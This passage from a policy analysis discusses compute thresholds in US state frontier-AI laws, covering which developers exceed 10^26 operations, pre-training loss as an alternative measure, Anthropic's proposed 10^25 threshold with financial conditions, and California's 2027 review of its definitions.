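Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had ever trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or started a training run meant to exceed that figure. The definition has no expiry date, so a company could keep the status indefinitely because of one large model, even if it released nothing else that the law requires it to disclose.

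### Who is above the threshold

Commentators commonly estimate that the state laws cover five to eight companies. This may be about right, since one large training run is enough to bring a company under the laws. But the estimate seems to rest partly on the assumption that every frontier company must have crossed 10^26 operations, which McCandlish's statement makes doubtful. The three models Epoch tracked above the threshold as of May 2026 came from only two companies, xAI and OpenAI.

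The number of companies covered is also a poor guide to the number of models covered. If eight companies each released six models in a year and only one of each company's models exceeded the threshold, officials would receive release reports on 8 of the 48. Forecasts of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 now look too high because they assumed that developers would keep putting most of their training compute into ever larger runs.

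The statement makes it less reliable to infer an undisclosed compute figure from a model's scores, because one model may be well above the threshold while another, about equally capable, is well below it. It doesn't cast doubt on Epoch's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4. That estimate is speculative, but it concerns another company, and xAI may have used far more compute than Anthropic did.

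One alternative is to measure what pre-training achieved instead of how much compute it used. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

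Researchers often express loss as perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

Loss here is the average per token, in natural-logarithm units. A loss of 2, for example, gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss threshold would catch a model that reached a low loss with unusually little compute, so it would avoid part of the drift that affects a fixed compute threshold.

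But as Kaplan points out, pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a base model, so they have the same pre-training loss and a loss trigger would treat them the same, even though R1 scored about twice as high on the AIME mathematics competition. Kaplan thinks that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but that a limit based on it would need other measures too.

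He and Pachocki were discussing voluntary limits on development. Under a disclosure law based on loss, regulators would have to measure every company's loss on the same text and keep that text out of the training data. A developer can calculate the planned number of operations before training, but it can't be certain of the loss.

### Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 operations that would apply only to large developers. In October David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that such a threshold would cover start-ups.

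He would be right if 10^25 were the only test. At the earlier price of $1.25 per 10^18 operations, a run of that size costs about $12.5 million, which many venture-backed companies could pay. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the rate cited earlier, the cost will fall to about $3 million in a little over four years. Cumulative counting would also cover companies that have never trained a large model, because a start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model already above 10^25 would have to count the original model's compute. Several Chinese models are near or above 10^25.

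Anthropic's draft, however, adds financial conditions, and a developer must meet only one of them to be covered. The table illustrates this with two figures from other laws and proposals: California's $500 million in revenue and Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion in yearly research spending.

| Developer | 10^25 alone | 10^25 and either financial condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $5 million in revenue and $30 million in spending that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered |
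| Start-up with $20 million in revenue and $15 million in spending that fine-tunes an open model of 2 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with no revenue and $2 billion in spending that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered |
| Company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered |
| Developer of any size whose largest model took 9 × 10^24 operations | Not covered | Not covered |

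The financial conditions therefore answer Sacks's objection for ordinary start-ups. They would still cover a very well-funded laboratory with no product, but such a company has billions of dollars and potentially a dangerous model, and its age is a poor reason to exempt it. Small companies would not have to count their operations, because their accounts would show that they were exempt. However, this depends on high financial thresholds. Thresholds of $20 million, instead of $500 million and $1 billion, would cover both of the small start-ups in the table.

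*AI #179 Part 2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an early analysis of a different bill, the FRONTIER Act. The analysis conceded that the bill would not end open-source AI but called it awful because the regulator could change the thresholds. That worry seems misplaced for the July version, which would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. It would be a fair concern under a law that allowed both, and legislators could address it by setting a minimum financial threshold in the statute.

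A better objection to a 10^25 threshold is that it might become outdated. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations in January 2027 could be achieved with just under 10^25 by early 2029.

The lower threshold would probably still cover the models McCandlish had in mind, assuming most of them took more than 10^25 operations to train. But it isn't clear why the law needs to exempt the smaller models of a company that is already large enough to be covered. SB 53's July 2025 drafts applied to all of a covered developer's foundation models. That design would cover Anthropic's models without anyone having to guess how many operations they took.

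### The 2027 review of California's definitions

Two think tanks published studies of the state laws that autumn. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a common approach based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three states also use the same compute threshold, so a model that falls below it in one state is likely to fall below it in all three, and the later laws offer little protection against a mistake in the first.

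*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is a guide to implementing SB 53. It describes the decision about which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and officials check their claims. For that purpose, a threshold that leaves out frontier models is a serious flaw, because the state would be learning about AI from an unrepresentative group of models.

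The report also recommends that California make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these choices. Tino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball at OpenAI and Michael Chen at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses these moves and states that the contributors completed their work beforehand.

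The Department of Technology's yearly review is the formal occasion to change California's threshold, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The definition of a frontier model must apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If some Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, the current definition no longer meets the Legislature's requirement.

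The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law. Europe's threshold of 10^25 supports lowering California's. But the statute also requires the department to align with any federal definition to the extent consistent with the statute's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with a threshold of 10^26, the department would be under pressure to keep that figure, and could depart from it only by arguing that it conflicts with the purposes of California's law.

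McCandlish's statement also bears on the instruction to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. The public learned that a leading company's models were below the compute threshold only because the company mentioned it in December, without figures, even though compute has always looked easier for outsiders to verify than capability tests. The department could recommend that every large developer confidentially report the training compute of each major model, whether above or below the threshold, so that officials would at least know which models the law was missing.

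It's uncertain how much of this year's evidence will shape the first recommendations. The department accepted public input until June 1, before the Hugging Face attack and six months before McCandlish's statement. It can still consider both because it must assess recent developments itself, but companies and researchers could not discuss them in their formal submissions. In August, the state's register entry for the review, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the deadline but no filed report.

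The three definitions that the department must review also do not include "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". Even if legislators lowered the compute threshold to zero, a company would not clearly have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face unless they also rewrote the incident definition.
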